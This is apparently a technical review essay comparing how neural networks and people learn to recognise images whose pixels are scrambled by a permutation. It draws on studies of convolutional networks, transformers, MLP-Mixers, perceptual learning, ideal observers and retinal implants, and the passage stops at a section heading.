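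Ivan then tried to recover some of the loss by replacing the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of dilated filters, which take in a 4 by 4 grid of pixels spaced four apart. Accuracy on fully scrambled CIFAR-10 rose to 62 percent. Ivan argues that scrambling turns short-range correlations into long-range ones, which dilated filters are more likely to capture. This is doubtful for a full permutation, because distance in the scrambled image is then unrelated to distance in the original. Sixteen pixels spaced four apart are as random a sample of the original photograph as sixteen adjacent ones. The gain probably comes from another change, such as the larger number of pixels per filter or the much smaller number of layers.

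### Fresh permutations

The error rates of roughly 2, 5 and 45 percent on MNIST in *Position* are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. *Position* also tested a fully connected network, and repeated every condition with two optimisers and two rules for when to stop training. The table gives the range of error rates across these variations.

| Test error (%) | Ordinary | Fixed permutation | Fresh permutations |
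|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.1–3.4 | 3.2–3.4 | 48.8–49.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4–2.5 | 4.1–6.0 | 43.7–46.0 |

*Position* describes errors of 49 to 50 percent as close to random guessing, so the task must have had only two classes. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90 percent. With two classes, an error of 46 percent is barely better than chance.

The small remaining advantage must come from the set of pixel values, since a fresh permutation preserves nothing else. For example, if the classes were odd and even digits, an image with very little ink would more often be a 1, and therefore odd. ResNet-50 gains slightly more from these values than the fully connected network does, although it does worse under a fixed permutation. Weight sharing is a plausible reason. A network that applies the same filters everywhere and averages the results can easily estimate the amount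 of ink, while a fully connected network has to learn from examples that all 784 positions count equally.

*Position* also gives a theoretical bound on the error, which depends on how likely a network is to fit all the training labels with random weights, before any learning. For the fully connected network, the bound is 14.2 percent both for ordinary digits and for digits scrambled by a fixed permutation. For ResNet-50, it rises from 10.1 percent for ordinary digits to 17.0 percent for scrambled ones. A ResNet with random weights is therefore less likely to fit the labels when the digits are scrambled. This means at least part of the bias comes from the architecture, although the calculation assumes an idealised, infinitely wide version of each network.

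The training images in *Position* must have had different permutations, because applying the same permutation to all of them would have left the fully connected network's bound at 14.2 percent, and it rose to 53.2 percent. *Position* describes the permutations as independent for the training and test sets, which could also mean one permutation for each set.

### Networks that work on patches

A convolutional network depends on an image's layout at every scale. Networks that cut the image into patches depend on it mainly at one scale, as an experiment with the MLP-Mixer shows. This network has no attention and no convolutional filters larger than a patch. In *MLP-Mixer* (2021), Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues built it from two alternating kinds of fully connected layer. One kind processes each patch separately, with the same weights for every patch. The other passes information between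 patches and has a separate weight for each patch position.

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a ResNet for comparison, on about 300 million labelled images from a private Google collection. They froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using five labelled examples of each category in ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used the classifier's accuracy to measure how much the network had learned.

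One version of the experiment shuffled the patches and also rearranged the pixels inside each patch, in the same way for all patches and images. The Mixer's results did not change, while the ResNet's accuracy dropped significantly. The Mixer is unaffected for the same reason as a fully connected network. Its first layer is fully connected within a patch, its later layers are fully connected across patches, and its random starting weights favour no particular order of pixels or patches.

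In the other version, one permutation moved pixels across the whole image. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by about 45 percent for the Mixer and about 75 percent for the ResNet. These must be relative drops, because the same ResNet design scores only 73.7 percent on ImageNet even after further training on it, which is too low to lose 75 percentage points. The Mixer kept a little over half of its accuracy and the ResNet about a quarter.

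A network made entirely of fully connected layers can still depend on pixel layout. The Mixer applies the same weights to every patch, which works because all patches of a photograph contain the same kinds of edge and texture. After a global permutation, each patch is a different random sample of 256 pixels, so no single set of weights suits them all.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much scrambling a standard vision transformer can tolerate. It used 16-by-16-pixel patches and trained on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. They swapped the same randomly chosen pairs of pixels in every image and varied the number of swaps up to nearly all of the 25,088 possible pairs.

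| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 82.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 81.9 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 80.5 |
| 20,000 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| 25,000 | 99.6 | 57.6 |

The first 20,000 swaps lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and the last 5,000 lowered it by another 19.9. After 20,000 swaps, about 52 of the 256 pixels in a typical patch are still in their original places. These are apparently enough for one set of weights to keep working on all the patches, with the displaced pixels acting as noise. Accuracy collapses only when almost no pixel is left in place. For a given number of swaps, accuracy also fell more when pixels could move further.

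The transformer classifies photographs mostly by what is inside the patches, and their order matters surprisingly little. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the position codes, which tell the transformer where each patch belongs, accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.2 percent. Without these codes, the network gives the same answer for any arrangement of the patches, so it would still score 81.2 percent if someone randomly shuffled the 196 patches in every photograph.

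### Transformers on single pixels

Nguyen and colleagues compared their single-pixel transformers, which have no built-in locality, with otherwise identical ones that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a small transformer scored 86.4 percent with single pixels and 83.7 percent with patches. On ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution, the largest transformer scored 76.9 percent with single pixels and 75.6 percent with patches. The single-pixel versions were also better at estimating how far away things in a photograph are, and slightly better at generating images.

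These results show that a network can learn well from images without built-in locality, but not that locality is harmful. A network with single-pixel patches processes four times as many pieces of the image as one with 2 by 2 patches, so it also does more computation. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for the same image, smaller patches helped at every size they tried. The training data may also provide some information about the layout, because networks are commonly trained on randomly shifted and resized crops of each photograph, and these crops depend on which pixels are neighbours.

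Using single pixels as patches takes far more computation, because a transformer compares every patch of the image with every other. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of the standard size, which makes about 38,000 comparisons in each layer. With single-pixel patches it has 50,176, which makes about 2.5 billion. Keeping the number of patches at 196 avoids the extra computation, but single-pixel patches then limit the image to 14 by 14 pixels, and accuracy is the worst of all the patch sizes tested. Nguyen and colleagues think this trade-off is why earlier researchers missed the result.

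The equivariance argument implies that a single-pixel transformer should learn scrambled images as well as ordinary ones, provided that any cropping happens before the scrambling. So a global permutation need not hurt a network that shares weights across positions, as long as the network does not group neighbouring pixels in advance.

### Recovering the layout from correlations

A single-pixel transformer has to learn from its training images which positions are related, but the amount of information it needs is modest. Specifying one of the 784! possible orderings of an MNIST image's pixels takes log₂(784!), or about 6,400 bits. That is only slightly more than the size of one uncompressed MNIST image, which has 784 pixels of 8 bits each.

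A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so a learner that relied on labels alone would need more than 1,900 of them to determine the permutation exactly. The images supply information about the permutation much faster, through the correlations ρ that Le Roux and colleagues converted into distances with the formula √(−log|ρ|).

For example, suppose four pixels, A, B, C and D, come from one row of a photograph, but nobody knows their order. Across many photographs, their values have the following correlations.

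| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.900 | 0.32 |
| C and D | 0.900 | 0.32 |
| D and B | 0.900 | 0.32 |
| A and D | 0.656 | 0.65 |
| C and B | 0.656 | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.387 | 0.97 |

Only one row, or its mirror image, fits these distances, with the pixels evenly spaced in the order A, C, D, B. The spacing is even because the correlations in this example follow a bell curve. If pixels at a distance r have the correlation exp(−r²/s²), where s is a constant, the formula gives r/s, which is proportional to the true distance. Correlations in real photographs follow this curve only roughly, and those between distant pixels are weak and hard to estimate. Isomap, the algorithm that draws the map, avoids this problem by adding up many short steps between close neighbours.

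Le Roux and colleagues needed only about a thousand images to recover an approximate map of the pixel layout. The Mixer and the ResNet trained on 300 million scrambled images and still lost much of their accuracy. Those images contained more than enough information to work out the layout, but neither network could change its own connections to use it. Someone who first rebuilt the map and put the pixels back in place could train an ordinary convolutional network on the result.

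### Learning the layout during training

Some networks do learn the layout as a by-product of training on a task. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Ingrosso and Goldt trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer to sort artificial images into two classes. They generated each image as a smooth random pattern with the same statistics at every position, then sharpened it by an adjustable amount. Strong sharpening gave the images clear edges, and after training on these images, many hidden units responded only to a small patch of the image, much like the filters of a convolutional network.

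As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images, which had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges or other additional structure. The network did not develop localised units, even though the control images still contained the layout, which Le Roux and colleagues can map from pairwise correlations alone. Whether a learner uses the layout therefore depends on its learning rule as well as on what the data contain.

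Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved a related result for transformers. In their artificial task, an image consists of patches that belong to hidden groups of equal size. Each patch contains a certain feature, the same feature with its sign reversed, or only noise. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains the feature with the same sign, and that sign is the image's label. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain the feature, with a random sign. The members of a group may be neighbours or scattered across the image.

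For example, suppose there are 36 patches in nine groups of four. All four patches in one group are marked +1, and each of six other groups has one stray patch marked −1. The correct label is +1, but the marks add up to −2, so a learner that only adds them gets the label wrong. A learner with the grouping information can average the marks within each group and cube the result. The first group then gives 1, and each group with a stray mark gives (−1/4)³, or about −0.016. The total is about 0.91, which is positive and so gives the correct label.

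The simplified transformer in the proof can compute this kind of answer. Its output is

F(X) = Σᵢ σ(D Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ⟨v, Xⱼ⟩),

where D is the number of patches and Xⱼ is the content of patch j. The vector v is the network's current guess at the feature, and ⟨v, Xⱼ⟩ measures how well the patch matches it. Sᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to position j. The function σ raises its input to an odd power, such as the cube in the example, and adds a small multiple of the input. At the start, every position gives equal attention to all the others, apart from small random differences, so the network does not know the groups.

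Jelassi and colleagues show that gradient descent then goes through three phases. In the first, v comes to resemble the feature while the attention hardly changes. At this point the network adds up marks across the whole image, which fails because there are too many strays. In the second phase, the attention between positions in the same group grows much faster than the attention between positions in different groups, because positions in the same group often carry the same sign. In the third, v grows again until the network labels almost every image correctly. At the end, each position gives the most attention to exactly the members of its own group.

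Jelassi and colleagues also prove that some transformers solve the task with attention that picks out the wrong patches, so the task does not force this outcome. Gradient descent finds the solution whose attention matches the true groups, so the preference comes from the learning rule together with the architecture. If the feature changes but the groups stay the same, the trained network can reuse what it learned about the groups and needs only a small number of new examples. That number grows with a power of log D, while for a learner that does not know the groups it grows with a power of D.

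The proof covers a network whose attention depends only on position, while an ordinary transformer's attention also depends on what the patches contain. This restriction seems fairly mild in practice, since a transformer with it scored 68.9 percent on ImageNet and an ordinary one scored 71.9. The choice of data matters more. When Jelassi and colleagues filled the patches with Gaussian noise and took the labels from a small convolutional network, a transformer learned to predict the labels well but did not learn the groups. Ingrosso and Goldt's control also suggests that the data matter, using a different architecture and task.

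Jelassi and colleagues also tested transformers on CIFAR-100 photographs. They cut each photograph into tiles, shuffled the tiles the same way in every photograph, and trained two convolutional networks and a transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The convolutional networks did badly when the tiles were small. The transformer did equally well with every tile size, but this was an easy test for it. No tile was smaller than a patch, so the shuffling moved only whole patches, and a transformer whose position codes start out random has no preferred order for those. The 25-point loss that Nguyen and colleagues found came from moving pixels between patches, which this test didn't do.

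The researchers compared the position codes learned by a transformer that had trained on the smallest tiles. Positions with similar codes formed no visible pattern on the scrambled grid, but they lay close together once the researchers restored the original order. The transformer had learned from scrambled photographs which patches were neighbours in the originals.

### Learning scrambled letters without labels

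All these experiments on recognising scrambled images train the network with labels. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn to name scrambled letters without them. They took text from English Wikipedia, replaced each letter with a randomly chosen handwritten example, and scrambled every picture with the same permutation. The network received about two million of these pictures in the order of the text.

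Instead of labels, training uses a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, an h follows a t about 14 percent of the time. The network, which is fully connected and has one hidden layer of 64 units, takes a picture and outputs a probability for each of the 26 letters. The table converts these into predicted probabilities for the next letter. The network then processes the next picture, and training adjusts its weights so that the predicted and output probabilities agree. The network could make them agree by giving the same output for every picture, so the training objective also requires the prediction to pick out the right picture from all the others.

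The best network trained without labels named 82.1 percent of new letters correctly, compared with 82.3 percent when trained with labels and 3.8 percent for guessing. On photographs from 26 of the CIFAR-100 categories, each standing for a letter, it reached 23.8 percent without labels and 33.4 percent with them. Knowing only how common each letter is did not help, with scores below 5 percent in both cases. Frequencies can't distinguish l from h, for instance, because the two are almost equally common in the text.

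Nearly matching the network trained with labels is a modest standard, since the best image classifiers score around 96 percent on these letters. Most training runs also got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues had to start 64 networks and keep the one that best fitted the table. The table came from the same source as the text, and it is not known how well the method would work with other kinds of text.

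All the structure the network needs is in the sequence of letters, which scrambling the pixels does not change. The network never recovers the layout of the pictures, and it would learn just as well if they had none. Reading the scrambled text is like solving a substitution cipher in which each letter has thousands of different symbols, and the solver has to work out which symbols stand for the same letter.

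### Closure of shapes

We cannot tell from accuracy whether a network that learns from scrambled images organises shapes as people do. For example, people tend to see a whole triangle when shown its three corners with the middle of each side missing, a well-studied effect called closure. The Gestalt psychologists described closure in the early twentieth century and thought it was innate. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), Kim, Reif and colleagues tested whether a network could learn it from photographs.

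They used drawings of complete triangles, of three corners in the right arrangement, and of three corners each turned the wrong way. They measured closure by comparing the network's internal response to each type of drawing:

closure = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete).

Here, s is the cosine similarity between two lists of unit activities, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. A positive result means the network represents the aligned corners as more similar to a complete triangle than it does the disordered corners. The complete triangle always had a different orientation from the corners, so overlapping pixels could not produce the effect.

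Inception, a convolutional network, showed closure when trained on ImageNet, and the effect grew as more of each side was visible, as it does in people. The network showed no closure when trained on photographs with shuffled pixels or on white noise. The pattern was the same with a smaller convolutional network and only three categories of photograph.

The wiring of a convolutional network produces a little closure by itself, training on ordinary photographs strengthens it, and training on shuffled ones removes it. Kim and colleagues found weak closure even in an untrained network with random weights. Learning too little probably doesn't explain why the network trained on shuffled photographs lacked closure. They expected that network to memorise its training images without being able to classify new ones, but a network trained on ordinary photographs with random labels can't classify new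 images either, and it still showed weak closure.

A fair test of closure would shuffle the test drawings with the same permutation as the training photographs. A network trained only on shuffled photographs has never seen an intact triangle, which is as unfamiliar to it as a scrambled one is to a network with ordinary training. If the drawings are left intact, the missing closure could be due to unfamiliar input as much as to a different way of organising shapes.

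The comparison with fully connected networks avoids this problem because it uses ordinary photographs and triangles. Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on three categories and matched them for accuracy. Only the convolutional networks showed closure, so two networks can classify the same photographs equally well and still differ in whether they represent three corners as a triangle. But the test was small, because the fully connected networks could not match the convolutional ones on the full set of 1,000 categories.

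Closure in this sense is also weaker than closure in people. In a 2018 study, Baker and others trained an existing convolutional network to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, then tested it on rectangles with parts of their sides missing. Specks of noise along the missing parts affect people's answers, as if those parts were there, but Baker and others found no such effect in the network. Kim and colleagues reply that the missing parts may influence a network's internal representation without affecting its response to individual pixels, but they do not claim that their network models human perception.

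## What people can learn from patterns unlike natural images

The networks described so far trained on thousands of scrambled images. No published study appears to have given people comparable training, in which they see many images scrambled by the same permutation and are told the right answer after each one. The claim that people cannot learn this task is therefore an inference from how scrambled images look at first sight and from experiments with other unnatural patterns.

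### The missing experiment

Researchers have shown people scrambled images for other purposes. For *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition* (2022), two of the authors tested themselves on shuffled photographs after practising on 17 images. The practice images differed in how finely and how thoroughly they were shuffled, so there was no single rearrangement to learn. In an experiment in *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, five people watched videos of runners in which the rows of pixels kept the same shuffled order for the whole session. But the experimenters measured how the videos changed the apparent speed of later movement, not whether anyone came to recognise the runners.

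The missing experiment would be laborious but feasible. Volunteers in a similar experiment have kept up a pace of 400 trials an hour, at which one person would need 25 hours to get through the 10,000 digits used in *Position*. The final test would need new digits, because a person might memorise the old ones.

### Learning to identify noise textures

People can learn to identify patterns that depict nothing. In *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) trained 96 students on random textures, made by filtering noise until only broad light and dark blobs remained. Each texture appeared for a fifth of a second, at one of seven contrasts and with one of three amounts of noise on top. The student then tried to pick it out from ten small pictures, and a tone indicated whether the choice was right. In the first 21 trials, the groups averaged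 between 15 and 21 percent correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The students did 21, 63, 105 or 840 trials on the first day and 840 on the second. On the second day, half of each group saw the same ten textures and the other half saw ten new ones. Bennett and colleagues compared the two halves over the first 105 trials of that day. After 840 practice trials, the students with familiar textures did clearly better than those with new ones. The difference was only just statistically significant after 105 practice trials, and there was no reliable difference after 21 or 63. The advantage grew with the logarithm of the amount of practice, so each fivefold increase in practice added about the same amount. A second experiment, with a week between the sessions, found a similar advantage.

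Some of the learning carried over to new textures. Students who switched textures did much better than beginners had in their first 21 trials, although part of that gain came from practice on the second day. More practice on the first day did not significantly help the students who switched.

Practice at detecting textures carries over completely to new textures. Hussain and Bennett (2020), in *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, asked people to decide whether a noisy image contained a faint texture. Over two days of 560 trials each, the 77 people in the analysis improved, and those who switched to new textures on the second day improved at least as much as those who did not. Hussain and Bennett had expected this because the features of a faint texture are rarely visible, so people cannot learn to look for particular ones as they can when identifying one texture out of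 ten.

Remembering ten fixed textures is much easier than learning a scrambled category. A single blob that is always in the same place, such as a bright one near the top left corner, may be enough to pick out one texture from ten. Scrambled 5s have no such feature, because people write 5s differently and the ink of each new one falls on a different set of scattered pixels. The learner has to find out which of the 784 positions tend to contain ink in a 5 and combine weak evidence from many of them. Someone who memorised ten scrambled digits could still fail to name an eleventh. The textures are also easier because their neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike. In a 256-pixel image with two to four cycles of light and dark, each blob is about 32 to 64 pixels wide.

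### Five people and a fixed distortion

The experiment closest to the missing one used a distortion that, like a permutation, loses no information. In *Learning to see again*, Esquenazi, Meier and colleagues (2021) trained five adults for 20 sessions of about an hour each. In each trial, participants saw a word such as "clock", then a distorted picture of a room, and had up to two seconds to decide whether the room contained that object. There were 17 rooms and 45 objects, and the objects varied in size, position and angle. This produced more than 13,000 different pictures, too many to memorise.

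Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. Esquenazi and colleagues used a filter to divide these patterns into two halves, a and b, so that the original picture is a + b. If we measure brightness from mid-grey, multiplying by −1 swaps light and dark. One eye saw a − b and the other saw b − a. Someone who knows the filter could recover the original from either eye's picture by reversing the subtracted half again.

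This distortion is an orthogonal transformation, because a and b share no striped patterns and changing the sign of one leaves all distances between pictures the same. The equivariance theorem therefore implies that a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights would learn exactly as well from either eye's pictures as from the originals.

The five people found the distorted pictures hard to interpret at first but improved throughout. Esquenazi and colleagues measured performance by d′, which compares how often a person says "yes" when the object is present and when it is absent. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The fitted value rose from 1.07 in the first session to 2.26 in the last. For someone with no preference for either answer, that means going from about 70 to about 87 percent correct. The largest jump came between the first and second sessions,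 and Esquenazi and colleagues attribute the fast early gains to learning the task. Over the 14 middle sessions, d′ rose more slowly, by about 0.04 per session, but the rise was statistically reliable.

Tests before and after training narrow down what the participants learned. They did equally well when a grey screen covered one eye and when the two eyes' pictures were swapped, so the learning was not specific to an eye. When Esquenazi and colleagues replaced the reversed half of each picture with random noise, performance was good even before training, with a d′ of 2.3. The unreversed half was evidently enough to recognise most objects, and the reversed half had been interfering.

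The participants may therefore have learned to ignore the reversed half, or to make better use of the normal half, without learning to undo the distortion. Esquenazi and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart. Under this distortion, an object still looks the same wherever it is in the picture. A pixel permutation would destroy that regularity and leave no normal half to rely on. The experiment shows that adults can improve for weeks on a fixed and very unnatural distortion, but it is weak evidence that they could learn a permutation.

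### Comparing people with an ideal observer

An ideal observer is a calculation that uses all the information in an image to give the best possible answer. Comparing people's performance with it shows how much of their error comes from a lack of information in the image and how much comes from failing to use that information.

Katkov, Harris and Sagi (2015), in *Visual perception of order-disorder transition*, made this comparison for ten kinds of texture. Each texture was a grid of 32 by 32 blurred spots with three possible brightness levels. A rule for each kind of texture gave every arrangement I an energy U(I), which was lowest for the most orderly arrangements. Katkov and colleagues then drew arrangements with the probability

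P(I) = e^(−βU(I))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, all arrangements are equally likely and the result is noise. As β increases, the texture becomes more regular. People saw four patches, three of them noise, and had to find the fourth.

The ideal observer was nearly perfect at levels of order where people were still guessing, because it adds up many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose neighbouring spots have the same brightness a third of the time in noise and 40 percent of the time in a slightly ordered texture. A 32 by 32 grid has 1,984 neighbouring pairs, so about 661 match in noise and 794 in the texture. Chance variation in the noise count is only about 21, so anyone who counts every pair can easily tell the two apart. Someone who compares only 20 pairs expects 6.7 matches in noise and 8 in the texture, with chance variation of about 2, and can do little better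 than guess.

People also ignored simpler information, the proportions of the three brightness levels. Katkov and colleagues calculated that an observer using only these proportions could outperform people on all but one kind of texture. In another experiment, they made the noise patches by shuffling the spots of the target patch, so all four patches had the same proportions. People's performance hardly changed for eight of the ten textures, so they had not been using the proportions. This may be particular to the task, since *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* cites evidence that people can tell some textures apart by the distribution of brightness.

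Katkov and colleagues conclude that people did not fully adapt to the statistics of the textures during the experiment. But the ideal observer had the formula for P(I) from the start, while the participants had to work out what to look for, and in one experiment they had to do so with all ten kinds of texture mixed together. The gap between their performance and the ideal observer's combines the effects of not knowing the rule, noise in the visual system and failure to add up evidence across the patch.

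A calculation based on how well each small part of a texture fitted the overall pattern came much closer to human performance. People are apparently sensitive to some regularities but not to others that are just as informative.

### Sensitivity to the statistics of natural scenes

The regularities that people notice most easily are the ones that vary most between natural scenes. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) measured both properties in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*. They cut 724 photographs of natural scenes into patches, removed the average correlation between pairs of pixels, and turned the brighter half of each patch white and the darker half black. They then examined each patch through a 2-by-2-pixel window. Four black or white pixels can form 16 patterns, and nine numbers describe how often each pattern occurs in a patch with equal amounts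 of black and white.

Four of these numbers describe pairs of pixels, four describe groups of three, and one describes all four pixels. The number for horizontal pairs is high if side-by-side pixels usually match and negative if they usually differ. Across the patches, the numbers for horizontal and vertical pairs varied most, followed by those for diagonal pairs, then the one for all four pixels, then those for groups of three.

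Four people then looked for an artificial texture against black and white noise, or for noise against a texture. Each image appeared for 120 milliseconds, and only the chosen statistics distinguished target from background. All four people were more sensitive to the statistics that varied more in the photographs. The cosine similarity between sensitivity and variation was between 0.987 and 0.999, depending on how Hermundstad and colleagues had processed the photographs. These values were consistently higher than chance would produce, even though two lists of positive numbers of similar size can score high by chance.

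Hermundstad and colleagues explain the match by arguing that the brain has limited resources and that a feature that is nearly the same in every scene provides little information about the scene in view. If this is right, people are poorly equipped for scrambled images, because the informative relations in those images are between distant pixels, and natural scenes would not have led the brain to devote resources to such relations. The match cannot show whether the tuning arose through evolution or over a lifetime of looking, because both would favour the same features. Each participant made 47,520 judgements, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain the order.

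### How a brain knows where a signal came from

Neighbouring points on the retina send their signals to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, an arrangement called a retinotopic map. Short connections within the cortex can therefore compare neighbouring parts of an image, much as a small window does in a convolutional network. When someone looks at a scrambled digit, the map is still intact, but signals from pixels that were neighbours in the original image now arrive at distant parts of it.

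The map in the cortex does not explain how the brain knows where a signal came from. A scientist looking at the cortex can see that two active cells are neighbours, but the brain has no inner observer to see this. The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze recognised this problem and argued that each signal needs a "local sign", a property that ties it to a place, and that its position in the brain cannot serve as one.

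Koenderink (1990), in *The brain a geometry engine*, proposed that correlations between signals provide the local sign. He noted that people can reassemble a scrambled jigsaw puzzle because neighbouring pieces fit together, but can't restore a scrambled mosaic of plain square stones unless the stones are numbered. In vision, correlations between signals play the same role as the fit between jigsaw pieces. Koenderink imagined a simple animal with three eyespots in a row, whose fields of view overlap. Its brain could use the correlations to work out which eyespot lies in the middle, even if its nerve fibres were rearranged, much as the algorithm of Le Roux and colleagues recovers the layout of pixels.

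Koenderink shows that a brain could unscramble a fixed permutation given enough experience and the right circuits, but not that an adult brain does so. He also describes a patient, reported by Hess in 1982, with amblyopia, a condition in which one eye sees poorly although its optics are normal. The patient's amblyopic eye could resolve fine patterns as well as the other eye but was almost useless for reading a letter chart. The patient described its view as scrambled, with all the pieces present but impossible to put together. Koenderink interprets this as a missing local sign. If he is right, daily use of the eye had not restored the local sign, though the patient could always rely on the other eye.

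Adults can adapt to some rearrangements of the whole visual field. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes a long series of experiments in which people wore prisms, lenses or mirrors that turned their view upside down, reversed it or shifted it sideways. Turning an image upside down is a fixed permutation of its pixels, but it keeps every pixel next to its old neighbours and leaves edges and shapes intact. People therefore have to relearn only where things are and how to reach for them.

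### Scrambling within the visual pathway

Nerve fibres between the eye and the cortex do not connect with perfect precision, so some scrambling may occur in everyone. Zhu and Baldwin (2026), in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, simulated errors at two stages of this pathway. They built letters from small striped patches, like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. To imitate errors in the cells' output, they moved whole patches by random distances, which leaves the stripes in each patch intact ("cortical" scrambling). To imitate errors in the cells' input, they moved the round spots that make up each patch, which disturbs the orientation of the stripes as well as their position ("subcortical" scrambling).

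Zhu and Baldwin increased the scrambling until 20 people could identify only 62 percent of the letters. They trained convolutional networks on the scrambled letters as a benchmark, because cortical and subcortical scrambling are not directly comparable. Relative to the networks, people tolerated more cortical than subcortical scrambling. People can thus identify letters fairly well when the pieces are displaced, as long as each piece keeps its orientation.

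A second comparison gave the opposite order. Zhu and Baldwin removed patches from the letters until the networks did as badly as people. Under cortical scrambling, the networks needed a smaller share of the patches to match people, so people used the available patches less efficiently. Both results can be true because intact patches repeat much of the same information, so a network can lose many of them and still read the letter, and a person can read it without using them all.

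One result suggests that wiring plays a role. People tolerated slightly more subcortical scrambling with their dominant eye than with the other, but showed no such difference for cortical scrambling or ordinary noise. Signals from the two eyes are still separate at the stage that subcortical scrambling imitates, so a difference between the eyes' connections could produce this pattern. The evidence is weak because the difference was barely statistically significant and was one of three that Zhu and Baldwin tested.

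The displacements were random, so the experiment measured how well networks and people tolerate disorder, not whether they can learn a particular rearrangement. The networks had also trained specifically on scrambled letters, while the people relied mostly on a lifetime of reading ordinary ones.

### Adapting to retinal implants

Some blind people have spent years learning from the abnormal signals of a retinal implant, which converts a camera's picture into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving cells of the retina. In natural vision, "on" cells respond when a spot gets brighter and "off" cells when it gets darker, so one kind is quiet while the other is active. An implant makes both fire at once. Esquenazi and colleagues designed their distortion to roughly imitate this problem.

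The adult visual cortex can change in response to such signals. *Neuroplasticity in adult human visual cortex* (2020) reviews work on people who lost their sight in adulthood to retinitis pigmentosa, a disease of the retina. After they received an implant, their primary visual cortex slowly began to respond to the artificial stimulation. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, the cortex can still turn coarse artificial signals into meaningful perception after decades of blindness.

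The resulting vision is useful but poor. Esquenazi and colleagues note that the implants have few electrodes and that the retina is often damaged, so poor vision does not necessarily mean the brain has failed to learn. They also report that users of the Argus II implant choose to wear it only a couple of hours a day, possibly because interpreting its signals is tiring. Adults with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, adapt much faster and need only hours of training.

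Experiments on monkeys suggest that relearning in the primary visual cortex is slow and local. In a 2010 study by Ni and Maunsell, described by Esquenazi and colleagues, monkeys learned to detect weak electrical stimulation at one point there. After more than 10,000 trials, they could detect a current about a tenth as strong as the original. But they became worse at seeing light at the corresponding point in their field of view, a change that reversed when they were retrained with light. If people learned scrambled images by the same means, they might have to give up some of their ordinary vision. However, people switch easily between some altered forms of vision, such as when they put on glasses, so the monkeys' trade-off may not apply.

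A retinal implant leaves the retinotopic map largely intact, because neighbouring electrodes stimulate neighbouring parts of the retina. Users still have to learn what the unnatural signals mean, but not which signals come from neighbouring parts of the retina.

### Wiring, expectations and limited capacity

People may struggle with scrambled images for any of three reasons. Their visual system may have fixed local wiring that cannot combine related pixels that are far apart. They may have learned from natural scenes to expect relations that scrambling destroys. Or they may be unable to attend to and remember enough scattered pixels at once.

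The order-disorder study is the most useful for isolating limited capacity. Katkov and colleagues used unscrambled target textures with regular relations between spots, yet people were guessing where the ideal observer was nearly perfect. People can therefore miss plentiful information even when locality is intact. They might likewise fail to read scrambled digits because they have to combine hundreds of weak clues, however those clues are arranged. The texture experiments help to separate kinds of learning. Improvement at detection carried over to new textures, but part of the improvement at identification did not, so that part must involve memory for particular patterns.

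Fixed local wiring would explain why people adapt to upside-down vision, which keeps neighbouring points together, but it would not by itself make a permutation impossible to learn. Ivan's convolutional network still learned a good deal from scrambled photographs because its later layers combine information from the whole image. Later areas of the visual cortex also combine signals over large parts of the visual field, so local wiring in the early areas could be a handicap that people partly overcome with practice.

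Learned expectations should weaken as people gain experience with a new kind of image. Esquenazi and colleagues' participants improved steadily, which fits this prediction, but they could have improved by ignoring half of each picture. Hermundstad and colleagues' results fit learned expectations and inherited wiring equally well. No experiment on adults with ordinary sight can fully separate the two, because years of visual experience have already acted on their wiring. Separating them requires controlling what an animal sees from birth.

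## People and networks recognising the same distorted images

Most studies that compare people directly with networks use recognition tests. People take these tests after a lifetime of seeing, while a network has learned only from its training set. A difference in scores can come from the structure of the brain or network, from experience or from how the researchers set up the test.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that an experiment's set-up alone can create a difference between people and networks. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs and lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At that limit, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points in a single step, while that of computer vision programs fell by only 14. The researchers concluded that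 human vision uses critical features that the programs lack, but they had chosen the crops at the limit of human recognition. When Funke and colleagues searched for a network's own limit in the same way, they found it at different crops, where the probability the network assigned to the right answer fell by 99 percentage points in one step.

Funke and colleagues advise researchers to match the task and procedure for people and networks as closely as possible, state any remaining differences in experience, and avoid treating human vision as the standard when interpreting the results.

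### Shuffled photographs

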